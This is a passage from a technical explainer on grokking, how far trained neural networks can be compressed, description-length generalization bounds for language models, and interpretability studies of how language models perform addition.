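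Another test is to remove weight decay once a network has generalized. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, did this with transformers that had learned from 50 examples to track how deeply nested each point is in a string of parentheses. With weight decay left on, the network scored 98.2% on new strings and the norm of its weights was 15. With weight decay removed, the norm grew to 40 but accuracy fell only to 97.3%. Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking, not generalization. These networks did keep the rule without weight decay, but weight decay must have helped them find it, because all 24 of Xu's runs with weight decay grokked and none of the 24 without it did.

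### Compression comes late

If grokking replaces a table with a short rule, the network's weights might become simpler. One measure of this is *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix has a substantial effect. Several groups noticed that effective rank falls around the time a network groks, and some proposed that pressure towards simpler weights causes grokking.

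Mehendale and Chopra tested the timing with 29 transformers. All of them memorized their training data within 250 steps, but they took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, however long that took. In 28 of the 29 networks, it began to fall only after accuracy on unseen pairs had started to rise.

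Mehendale and Chopra also forced matrices to have low rank from the start. The finished rule needed only about 13 directions in one matrix, well below the limit of 32. The networks took 14,350 steps to grok with this limit and 14,100 without it. Limiting the rank of the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. This holds for rank, but it doesn't rule out Varma and colleagues' account, which concerns the size of the weights.

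A network can also grok without becoming more compact in this sense. In the transformers, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values fell from 27–53 per matrix to 8–13. In the simpler network, the first layer still needed at least 122 of its 128 directions after grokking. The same network trained on random labels needed 123, so the count did not distinguish the network that had learned a rule from the one that had memorized noise.

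### A rule and a table together

In all these cases the training labels were correct, so a network that had learned the rule could lose its table and still fit them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, made some of the labels wrong. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the pairs modulo 113, and in the most extreme case gave 80% of these training pairs random wrong answers. A network that fits all of these roughly 5,100 wrong answers has to store nearly 35,000 bits, because no rule can compress random answers.

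Large networks did fit the wrong labels, and they became much less accurate on unseen pairs. But they had also learned the rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, the filtered network answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, even with 80% of the training labels wrong. The discarded frequencies, run by themselves, reproduced the wrong labels and were little use for anything else.

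So a network can have a general rule and still do poorly on new inputs, or do well on them while still having a table. Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from the table by sorting whole units into those that generalize and those that memorize, but this worked much less well than filtering frequencies, because most units did some of both.

Networks also fitted the wrong labels slightly before the right ones, which was unexpected because earlier studies had found that networks learn common patterns first and exceptions later. Liu and Lu suggest this happened because they used the whole dataset at every training step. They saw the same effect early in training on handwritten digits.

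### From clock arithmetic to language models

Large language models train under very different conditions from Nanda and colleagues' network, which went through the same 3,830 examples thousands of times after fitting them. A language model usually sees most of its text once or a few times and never fits it all, so it has no long period in which a rule could replace a finished table. By Song and Ye's formula, a model whose data far exceed its capacity would take impossibly long to memorize them. If the formula holds for text, such a model should learn general patterns without a delay, which agrees with what Morris and colleagues found.

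Varma and colleagues also advise caution because grokking is sudden only when a task, like modular arithmetic, offers two very different solutions and little in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, and probably involves many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and speed of learning. Varma and colleagues expect their ideas to apply to it, but without a single sharp transition. As suggestive evidence, they cite Aaditya Singh and colleagues, who found that transformers trained without weight decay first learned to use information in their input, then replaced this ability with answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, the ability stayed strong. Varma and colleagues think it lasted because using the input is the more efficient mechanism, but they didn't test that.

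Direct evidence from pretraining is scarce. Morris and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on real text, but they measured how much the models had stored, not whether one mechanism replaced another. The finding that strong weight decay helps language models on heavily repeated text fits Varma and colleagues' account, but also explanations in which weight decay only changes how training proceeds.

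The arithmetic results may still matter for narrow skills within a large model. The sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 take at most 77,000 bits, so a model with a billion weights could store that table about 47,000 times. Whether it learns a rule instead would depend on how many different sums it sees, how often they recur, and how the resources needed to store the sums compare with those needed to compute them in a model that is learning thousands of other things at once. Researchers have measured the point at which networks learn a rule instead of a table, but only in networks trained solely on arithmetic.

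## How far can trained networks be compressed?

Showing that a network has a short description requires producing one, and researchers have several methods for this. As with Kolmogorov complexity, each method gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so a failure to compress a network doesn't show that it is complex. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition would take about 227,000 bits even at one bit per weight, but the function it computes can be described in fewer than 700.

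### Fewer digits and fewer weights

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. With 16 values, a weight takes four bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods compress language models to four bits per weight or fewer with only a minor loss in performance. Because the rounded network still runs, quantization reduces its stored size as well as its description length, which leaves less room for a lookup table.

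Quantization can't go below one bit per weight, however little the network has learned. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a network with billions of randomly initialized weights, trained on a few examples. It must have a short description, since the random seed, the examples and the training program are enough to rebuild it. Yet its weights look almost as random as when training began, and rounding them too coarsely would change its outputs.

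Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least. Often only a small fraction are necessary, but a description of the pruned network must also record which ones remain. If one weight in ten survives, marking the survivors takes about 0.47 bits per original weight, and storing each survivor at eight bits adds 0.8. The total is about 1.3 bits per original weight, a third of what the unpruned network takes at four bits per weight. For language models, Qiu and colleagues report that quantization gives the best performance for a given number of bits.

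### Training in a small random subspace

A third method restricts training from the start. The programmer draws random starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix P, and then trains only a short list of numbers w:

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw .$$

A random seed regenerates $\theta_0$ and P, so the description needs only the seed, the program and w. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who adapted a language model with 335 million weights to a new task by training 200 numbers. The adapted model reached 90% of the performance that training all the weights gives. However, those 200 numbers describe only the change to the model, and most of what the model had learned was already in the pretrained weights.

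In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used a version of this method to train a language model from scratch. They combined the random subspace with the thin matrices of LoRA, and trained at most 200,000 numbers in place of the 124 million weights of GPT-2 Small. They rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 values, which takes about four bits per number. The description is then at most about 820,000 bits, roughly a five-thousandth of the size of GPT-2 Small at 32 bits per weight.

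The compressed model was much worse than an ordinary GPT-2 Small. It needed 10.53 bits to encode each token of unseen text, compared with 4.35 for GPT-2 Small and 15.62 for random guessing, and its sentences were often ungrammatical. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a good language model can be compressed as far as this poor one.

### Sending the training data instead of the weights

*Prequential coding* avoids describing the weights at all. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. They start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first label using the network's predictions, both train on that label, the sender encodes the second label using the updated network, and so on. If $p_i$ is the network after training on the first i − 1 labels, the message takes

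$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits. The receiver ends up with all the labels and can train the same final network from them. In practice, researchers retrain only after whole blocks of examples.

Blier and Ollivier used this code in 2018 to compress a dataset and a network together. They argued that the total must contain a description of the trained network but didn't establish how much of the total that description takes up, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A common estimate of the description's length is the total minus the bits that the final network would need to encode the same labels. Marty and colleagues used this difference to measure how simple a feature is. Qiu and colleagues object that the difference isn't the length of any actual code, because nobody could rebuild the network from a message that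 short.

Yang and colleagues partly justified the estimate. They proved that its average is at least the description length of the trained weights, under a code that gives short codewords to weights that this training procedure often produces. The proof requires that the final network predict its training labels well, but that its weights not come close to revealing all of those labels. It therefore doesn't cover a network that has strongly memorized its data, which is the case a size argument is meant to rule out. Still, across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, the estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between accuracy on training photographs and on unseen ones.

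Prequential codes for language models are far too long because they must encode the exact training text. At two bits per token, 15 trillion tokens take 30 trillion bits, over two hundred times the stored size of a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. Most of those bits record writers' particular word choices, which the model never retains.

*Requential coding*, the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, drops the exact text. The network to be described, called the student, generates candidate texts for its own training from a shared random seed. A second network, the teacher, trains on real data and picks one of the candidates, in such a way that the choice is statistically like a sample of the teacher's own writing. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate. The receiver regenerates that candidate, trains the student on it, and never needs the teacher. If $Q_t$ and $P_t$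 are the teacher's and student's probabilities at step t, the message takes about

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

bits, plus small terms. When the two networks agree, almost any candidate will do and the choice costs next to nothing. A disagreement of ten bits means choosing among roughly a thousand candidates. The number of candidates doubles with each further bit, so nobody sends the messages for a whole model. Researchers sample directly from the teacher and calculate how long the messages would have been.

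For models with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens, the requential code was shorter than four bits per weight, while the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computation, the requential code came to about one bit per weight, or 0.05 bits per training token. If a token takes two bits to store, such a model can hold at most about a fortieth of its training text. This limit is tighter than the one given by its memorization capacity.

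At a fixed loss, larger students had shorter codes, and so did groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions. Stored size can therefore grow while description length shrinks. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) had already suggested that the information per weight falls as models grow, but it relied on the prequential estimate, which is probably too high according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). Requential coding confirms the trend with a valid code.

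However, the code describes only the student, and a model trained in the ordinary way may contain details that its student lacks. The receiver also has to repeat the whole training run, and the resulting network is no smaller. The code therefore limits how much patternless information the student holds, but the student could still contain a long table whose entries follow a pattern.

### What a short code guarantees

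A network that fits many examples and has a short description must also do well on new examples from the same source. Suppose the loss on one example always lies in a range of width Δ, and let C be the length of the network's description in bits. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

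For a network chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that the training loss falls below the expected loss by t or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$. Training uses the data to choose the network, so the guarantee must hold for every network at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among the networks, and a network with a C-bit codeword gets a share of $2^{-C}$. The shares add up to at most one by the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which also limited the codewords in Harwood's table. Setting $e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}=2^{-C}\delta$ and solving for t gives the formula, except for the term 2 ln C, which accounts for marking where the description ends.

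Like Musat's limit on errors, this one is useful only if the examples outnumber the bits in the description. When C = n, the length of a table of n random yes-or-no labels, the square root is at least 0.59, so the formula allows an error rate of 59% on new examples, which is worse than guessing. If the network's description is a hundred times shorter than the table, the added error is about 6 percentage points. The guarantee concerns only behaviour, so it would also apply to a short list of common cases that fitted the data equally well.

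A language model's loss has no upper limit, since the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. To apply the formula to language models, Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction. They also counted whole documents as examples, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to individual tokens, which makes n so large that ordinary quantized models get useful bounds. The lengths below follow from the number of stored values and the bits each one takes.

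| Model | Weights | Method | Approximate length (bits) | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | Random subspace | at most 820,000 | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Larger GPT-2 | 849 million | Random subspace | at most 200,000 | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | 14 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 2 bits per weight | 26 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
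| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | 140 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

In the LLaMA2 bounds, which use a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, code length adds about 6 percentage points to the 7B model's bound on the next-token error rate and about 20 to the 70B model's. The larger model fits the text better but has a weaker guarantee, because the length of a quantized model's code grows with the number of weights. With requential codes, by contrast, Qiu and colleagues obtained bounds that improved as models grew.

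The token-level guarantee is also limited to contexts from the dataset, each with a freshly drawn next token. To test whether a lookup table could meet it, Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with tables that record how often each token followed each sequence of k tokens. The best table used one token of context and had a bound of 10.5 bits per token. The bound rose to 15.3 with two tokens and 22.4 with four, because the tables grew so fast. GPT-2's bound fell from 11.1 with one token of context to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. The tables came from a sample of only a million tokens and used a basic storage format, so better ones surely exist. But the trend is what one would expect if the network uses regularities that many contexts share.

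### The volume of good weights

These methods all depend on someone's skill at compression. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure that depends only on the network and its loss. It considers all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher, and asks how fast their volume V(ε) shrinks as ε falls. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

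$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where c is a constant and λ is the *local learning coefficient*.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, whose best values are both zero, and a setting is acceptable if its extra loss is at most ε. If the extra loss is $a^2+b^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If b has no effect and the extra loss is $a^2$, the acceptable settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so λ = 1/2. If the extra loss is $a^4$, the strip has width $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance ε 10,000 times stricter shrinks these regions by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10, so specifying an acceptable point takes about 13, 7 and 3 more bits. With d weights, λ is d/2 if every weight matters independently, and lower if some are redundant.

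Urdshals and colleagues turned this into a description length. Their code gives short codewords to functions that occupy a large volume of weight space, much as the simplicity-bias argument gives short codewords to functions that random weights often produce. For n examples, a description of the function followed by the data is about λ log n longer than the shortest possible code for the data. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their distribution exactly, and neither assumption holds for language models trained on text. They also estimated, by a less formal argument, that quantization needs about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits per weight to keep the extra loss below ε.

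They tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training, using models of up to 6.9 billion weights. To estimate λ, they sampled weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then quantized each copy more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. This is a large increase, which typically cuts the probability of the correct token by about 40%.

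Copies with a higher estimated λ needed finer quantization, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). The estimated λ and the precision needed both rose during training, so these models became less compressible as they learned, unlike the transformers whose weight matrices fell in rank after grokking. The estimates of λ depend on the settings of the sampling procedure, and nobody knows the true values for large transformers. The experiment therefore supports using λ to compare copies of a model, but doesn't establish how many bits any of them needs.

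### Facts that no rule can shorten

Some of what a language model learns has no short description. Unlike the sum of two numbers, the year a particular museum opened can't be worked out from a rule. Specifying that year takes about nine bits, even for someone who knows it was between 1500 and 2025.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions about such facts, from well-known to very obscure. Among the 93 open models used for calibration, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the logarithm of the number of weights accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number in use, as we'd expect if the facts are spread over all the weights.

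Among models of the same size, factual knowledge scores rose by 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By one estimate, the size needed for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year.

Li also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion weights, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

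Part of the correlation with size comes from how Li chose the questions. He sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This favours questions that separate large models from small ones. But his selection doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time, which is the better evidence that facts are hard to compress.

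Part of a language model resembles a table, storing separate information about each of many items. Quantization, which rounds the model's weights, affects this part first. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models either on number sequences generated by short formulas or on random ones. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy collapsed much sooner on the random sequences than on the formula-generated ones.

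Stored facts also set a lower limit on a network's description length, which compression methods can't do. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about two bits of randomly invented biographies per weight, so no code can describe those models in much less than two bits per weight unless the receiver already has the biographies. Real facts are harder to count because some are partly predictable from others, but how far a network can be compressed still depends on what it has learned as well as on its design.

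### A theorem about very wide networks

One theorem seems to allow far greater compression. In *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that a layer of d units can be replaced by one whose width grows only as a power of log d, with an error that approaches zero as d grows. Under further assumptions, the smaller network also behaves like the original throughout training.

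The proof treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are the m weights attached to it. Swapping two units doesn't change the network's output, so only the collection of points matters. If many points lie in a bounded region, some must be close together. A few points with adjusted importance can replace a tight cluster if they preserve its average, spread and higher moments up to some order k. This takes at most $\binom{m+k}{k}$ points. The remaining differences matter less when the function is smoother.

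In one test, Wang and colleagues cut a network from 10,000 units to 1,000 by matching moments up to order five. The task was to learn a function of two inputs, and the losses of the original and compressed networks stayed nearly identical during training.

The theorem requires smooth functions and bounded weights, and it holds m fixed while d grows. m is 3 for a unit with two inputs and one output, but in the thousands for a large language model. The simpler version of the theorem requires k to be at least m, so with m = 1,000 a cluster would have to contain more than $10^{600}$ units before any could be removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works slowly when m is large, but hope that language data vary in only about ten dimensions. Even with m = 10, and ignoring constants, $(\ln d)^{10}$ is smaller than d only for layers of more than $10^{15}$ units. How the compressed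 width grows in deep networks is an open question.

The theorem also cannot shorten every network's description. Some networks, like those Morris and colleagues trained, are filled to capacity with random data, and a narrower network could hold the same data only by storing more bits in each weight.

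## What must a compact network contain?

A network that gives far more correct answers than a table of its size could hold doesn't store each answer separately, but several very different mechanisms could produce those answers. The network might apply one rule to every input. It might use a rule to sort the inputs into a few cases and look up the answer for each case, or pass every input through shared feature detectors that feed a table. Or it might combine thousands of rough rules that each cover some of the inputs.

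### Tables behind rules

Harwood's hybrid reduces a number to its last digit and then looks up the answer in a table of ten squares. The largest square is 81, so each entry takes seven bits and the whole table takes 70. A list of the answers for the first million numbers would take about 3.3 million bits, because the ten possible answers are equally common. Knowing that the program is shorter than that rules out the list, but the program still looks up every answer in a table.

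As in the chess example, size limits how many rows such a table can have. If there are k possible answers, a program of L bits has room for about $L/\log_2 k$ arbitrary rows. To cover n inputs, each row must therefore serve, on average, at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 k}{L}$$

inputs. Take a million-bit program that gives a one-digit answer for every number below ten million. Each row must serve at least 33 inputs. The program might look only at the last digit, so that each of ten rows serves a million inputs. It might also look at the last five digits and have 100,000 rows that serve a hundred inputs each. Its size is compatible with both.

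If those 100,000 rows were filled at random, the table would take 332,000 bits. Almost no function of this kind has a program much shorter than that, so even the most compact network that computed the function would have to contain the table.

A trained network can detect useful features in its early layers and still have to memorize labels in its last ones. Anagnostidis and colleagues found this in an image classifier trained on random labels.

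### The same function from different mechanisms

A preference for simple functions doesn't determine which of these mechanisms a network contains. A function's Kolmogorov complexity depends only on its output for each input, so a table and a rule that give the same answers have the same complexity. When Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random networks, they measured the complexity of the 128 bits that describe each network's function, not of the computation its 2,001 parameters performed.

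For example, the function that copies its last input outputs 1 for 64 of the 128 input combinations. A network can compute it with one hidden unit that passes on the last input. A wider network could use 64 hidden units, each of which responds to only one of those 64 combinations. Each unit has a weight of 1 for the inputs that are on in its combination and −1 for the rest, with a threshold that only an exact match exceeds. Both networks produce the string 0101…, so any measure of that string gives the same value for both.

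Inferring an orderly mechanism from a simple function requires a further premise about the weights. One candidate is that tables need larger weights overall. In the example, the single unit needs two weights of 1, one incoming and one outgoing, while the 64 recognizers need eight weights each, or 512 in total. Leaving thresholds aside, a penalty on squared weights is 256 times as high for the table. Varma and colleagues use such a premise to explain grokking, and their experiments support it for modular addition. But in their account the table has the lower penalty when there are few training examples, so the premise can't hold for every amount of data.

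Another candidate is that tables occupy less of the space of possible weights. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, worked out a version of this idea for Turing machines. They take a universal machine, which reads another machine's code from a tape, and let each reading go wrong with a small adjustable probability. The probabilities turn the separate codes into points in a continuous space, so one can ask how quickly the loss rises around each code. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of single misreadings of entry i that would spoil the answer to input x. For a function H that has the same geometry as the loss, the curvature at the code is

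$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\bigr],$$

where $w_i$ measures the error in reading entry i and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over inputs. If misreading an entry never changes an answer, the curvature in that direction is zero and more of the surrounding space is acceptable.

The local learning coefficient gives a way to compare a table with a rule. Suppose a table has n entries, each of which affects the answer to a different input. The loss then curves upwards in n independent directions, so the coefficient is at least n/2. A rule that depends on r entries has a coefficient of at most r/2, however many inputs it covers. When r is smaller than n, the rule occupies more volume, and Bayesian inference with enough examples will favour it even though both give the same answers.

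Volume isn't the same as code length, since all the machines in this construction have the same number of symbols and states, so their codes are equally long. Murfet and Troiani show that a machine can have a low coefficient if it corrects its errors as it runs, because single misreadings do no harm. The favoured mechanism may therefore be the most fault-tolerant one. Their result concerns Bayesian inference over noisy Turing machines. Applying it to neural networks would require a similar result about weights, and evidence that gradient descent follows volume closely enough for the difference between volume and code length to matter.

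### Two skulls

A simple function can have a disorderly mechanism behind it in practice as well as in theory. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a nearly symmetrical skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

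Kumar and colleagues then plotted what each hidden unit computes across the picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and later units build on it, so the same weights serve both sides of the face. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers of irregular patches. Changing one weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing in several places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

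A rule can look messy in the wrong coordinates, as it did in networks trained on modular multiplication. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting combinations of units and by moving many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorderly. A better reason for caution is that the training data covered every pixel, so the network never had to generalize and could draw the skull perfectly without using its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the two sides, but they didn't test this.

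Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. They tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, three times on each of two versions of the same sum. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers every time, but always answered 10 instead of 9 when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that GPT-3 used separate mechanisms for the two versions. But a single mechanism could also have given both answers if it received a poorer representation of the numbers in the animal version. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake.

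The disorder doesn't seem inevitable. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, and penalized the second when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units. With the penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. The penalty, which ordinary training doesn't include, acts on the mechanism rather than the function, so it directly supplies the kind of premise that the argument from simple functions lacks.

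### Programs or shallow circuits

Researchers who look inside larger networks disagree about what they have found. One hypothesis, common among interpretability researchers and at AI companies, is that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs. A program here means a mechanism built from small pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs and passes its result to later pieces. The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took all of them could simply be a lookup table.

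The rule that small transformers learn for modular addition fits this description. So does part of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its car detector uses detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn use detectors for simpler shapes. The network reuses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, which keeps the mechanism small. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports reuse in a small transformer trained on modular addition, which uses the same addition circuit whether the numbers appear directly in the problem or as the values of variables.

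Supporters of the hypothesis also argue from size. By a classic theorem, any continuous method that can approximate every smooth function of d variables to within ε needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters, where r measures smoothness. For 1,000 variables, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about $10^{500}$ parameters. Image classifiers take more variables than this but have only millions of parameters, so the functions they learn must be special, and a natural guess is that these functions break down into simple steps. This argument is close to Ginsberg's reply about plans and has the same limits. It shows that the *function* has some structure, but it doesn't identify that structure or show that the network's mechanism shares it.

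There is also a problem of definition, because weights can change gradually from implementing one program to implementing another, and nobody knows where along the way the first program ends. Supporters hope that the kind of loss geometry Murfet and Troiani study will provide an answer. They explain the messiness of most networks by comparing them to an old games console, whose software would be very hard to recognize from the behaviour of single transistors. This explanation may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because failure to find a program never counts against it.

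On the rival view, a language model is more like a giant table whose entries are small circuits. Each circuit is shallow, because a signal passes through only about a hundred layers before the model outputs a token. The circuits share weights, so there can be many more of them than units, and the output of one can serve as the input of another. If this is right, a model could be very capable without containing anything like the planner in Altair's hypothesis about agents. Some of the evidence is impressionistic, such as the observation that models often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to work out a better one.

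One speculative guess is that a model with a trillion weights contains up to a quadrillion circuits. If there are that many, they can't be separate entries, because 3.6 bits per weight leaves only 0.0036 bits for each circuit. If it takes a hundred bits to specify a circuit, the model has room for 36 billion independent ones. A much larger collection would have to consist mostly of shared parts in different combinations, which is close to what the other side means by a program.

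The two views therefore differ less than they first seem to. A logic gate is itself a tiny table, and enough gates wired together can compute anything. The disagreement is about how much the pieces share and how long the chains are. Written reasoning makes the difference even less clear, because each token a model writes can become input to another pass through its layers, so even shallow circuits can carry out long computations.

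A transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board. This looked like evidence for a compact model of the game, but later work, which Kumar and colleagues cite, found that the transformer keeps track of the board with many narrow rules. One of them applies only when someone has just played on square A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4.

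### How language models add

The most detailed evidence comes from addition, where two groups studied several of the same models and described them very differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues gave four language models problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 3,200 in total for each arithmetic operation, were enough to get most answers right. The researchers matched 91% of these units to a simple pattern in the operands or the answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the types of pattern, which include values within a range, particular remainders, digit patterns and identical operands.

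One unit, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they tested the idea by switching off the units for one type of pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. When the model got an answer wrong, it usually had relevant heuristics, but together they raised the right answer's score too little.

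The model was large enough to store a table of sums. There are about 500,000 pairs of whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000, and a table of all the sums takes five million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store that table more than 5,000 times. The bag of heuristics isn't especially compact. Its 3,200 units have about 12,000 weights each, enough in total to store the table nearly thirty times. Some of these units probably have other functions too, but nothing suggests that training produced this mechanism because it was short.

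Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. The heuristics developed gradually, and switching off the relevant ones ruined the model's accuracy at every stage. So the heuristics did not replace a table of memorized answers, as the rule did in grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77%, 81% and 98% of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles,

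$$\Bigl[\,a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Bigr]\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100 .$$

The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix.

To check that GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its representation of 12 with the fitted helix for 36. This raised the score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59, by 86% as much as inserting the model's real representation of 36 did. A polynomial with the same number of terms achieved only 37%. The middle layers appear to combine the two helices into a helix for the sum, which the later layers turn into an answer, much as in the small transformers that learned modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, but they suspect that it uses the same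 trigonometric identities.

Much of the disagreement is over how to describe what the network does. A unit that responds when the sum ends in 8 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads one position on the circle with T = 10. Heuristics can also combine into an exact method. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding that Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the answer is around 92. If such estimates were always off by less than 5, 95 would be the only possible answer ending in 5.

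The accounts differ on whether the model first computes the sum in one common form that later layers read. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that such a form exists in GPT-J, though its effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The step that produces this form could still be a bag of heuristics. Representing numbers on circles doesn't by itself give a model a rule for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a smaller Llama model, trained further on arithmetic, whose internal activity reveals the last digit of each operand but hardly reveals the last digit of the sum. The model had not learned a procedure for adding numbers beyond its training range.

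Neither account covers carrying from one column to the next in long sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a noisy continuous quantity and then round it. *Close enough?* (2026) explains that noise in such a signal would tend to make the answers to long sums off by one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that the lack of a settled account of carrying casts doubt on whether models use the known circuits to add. It concludes more broadly that models probably use a mix of abstract reasoning and heuristics, which fits the evidence from addition.

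### Growing environments instead of short programs

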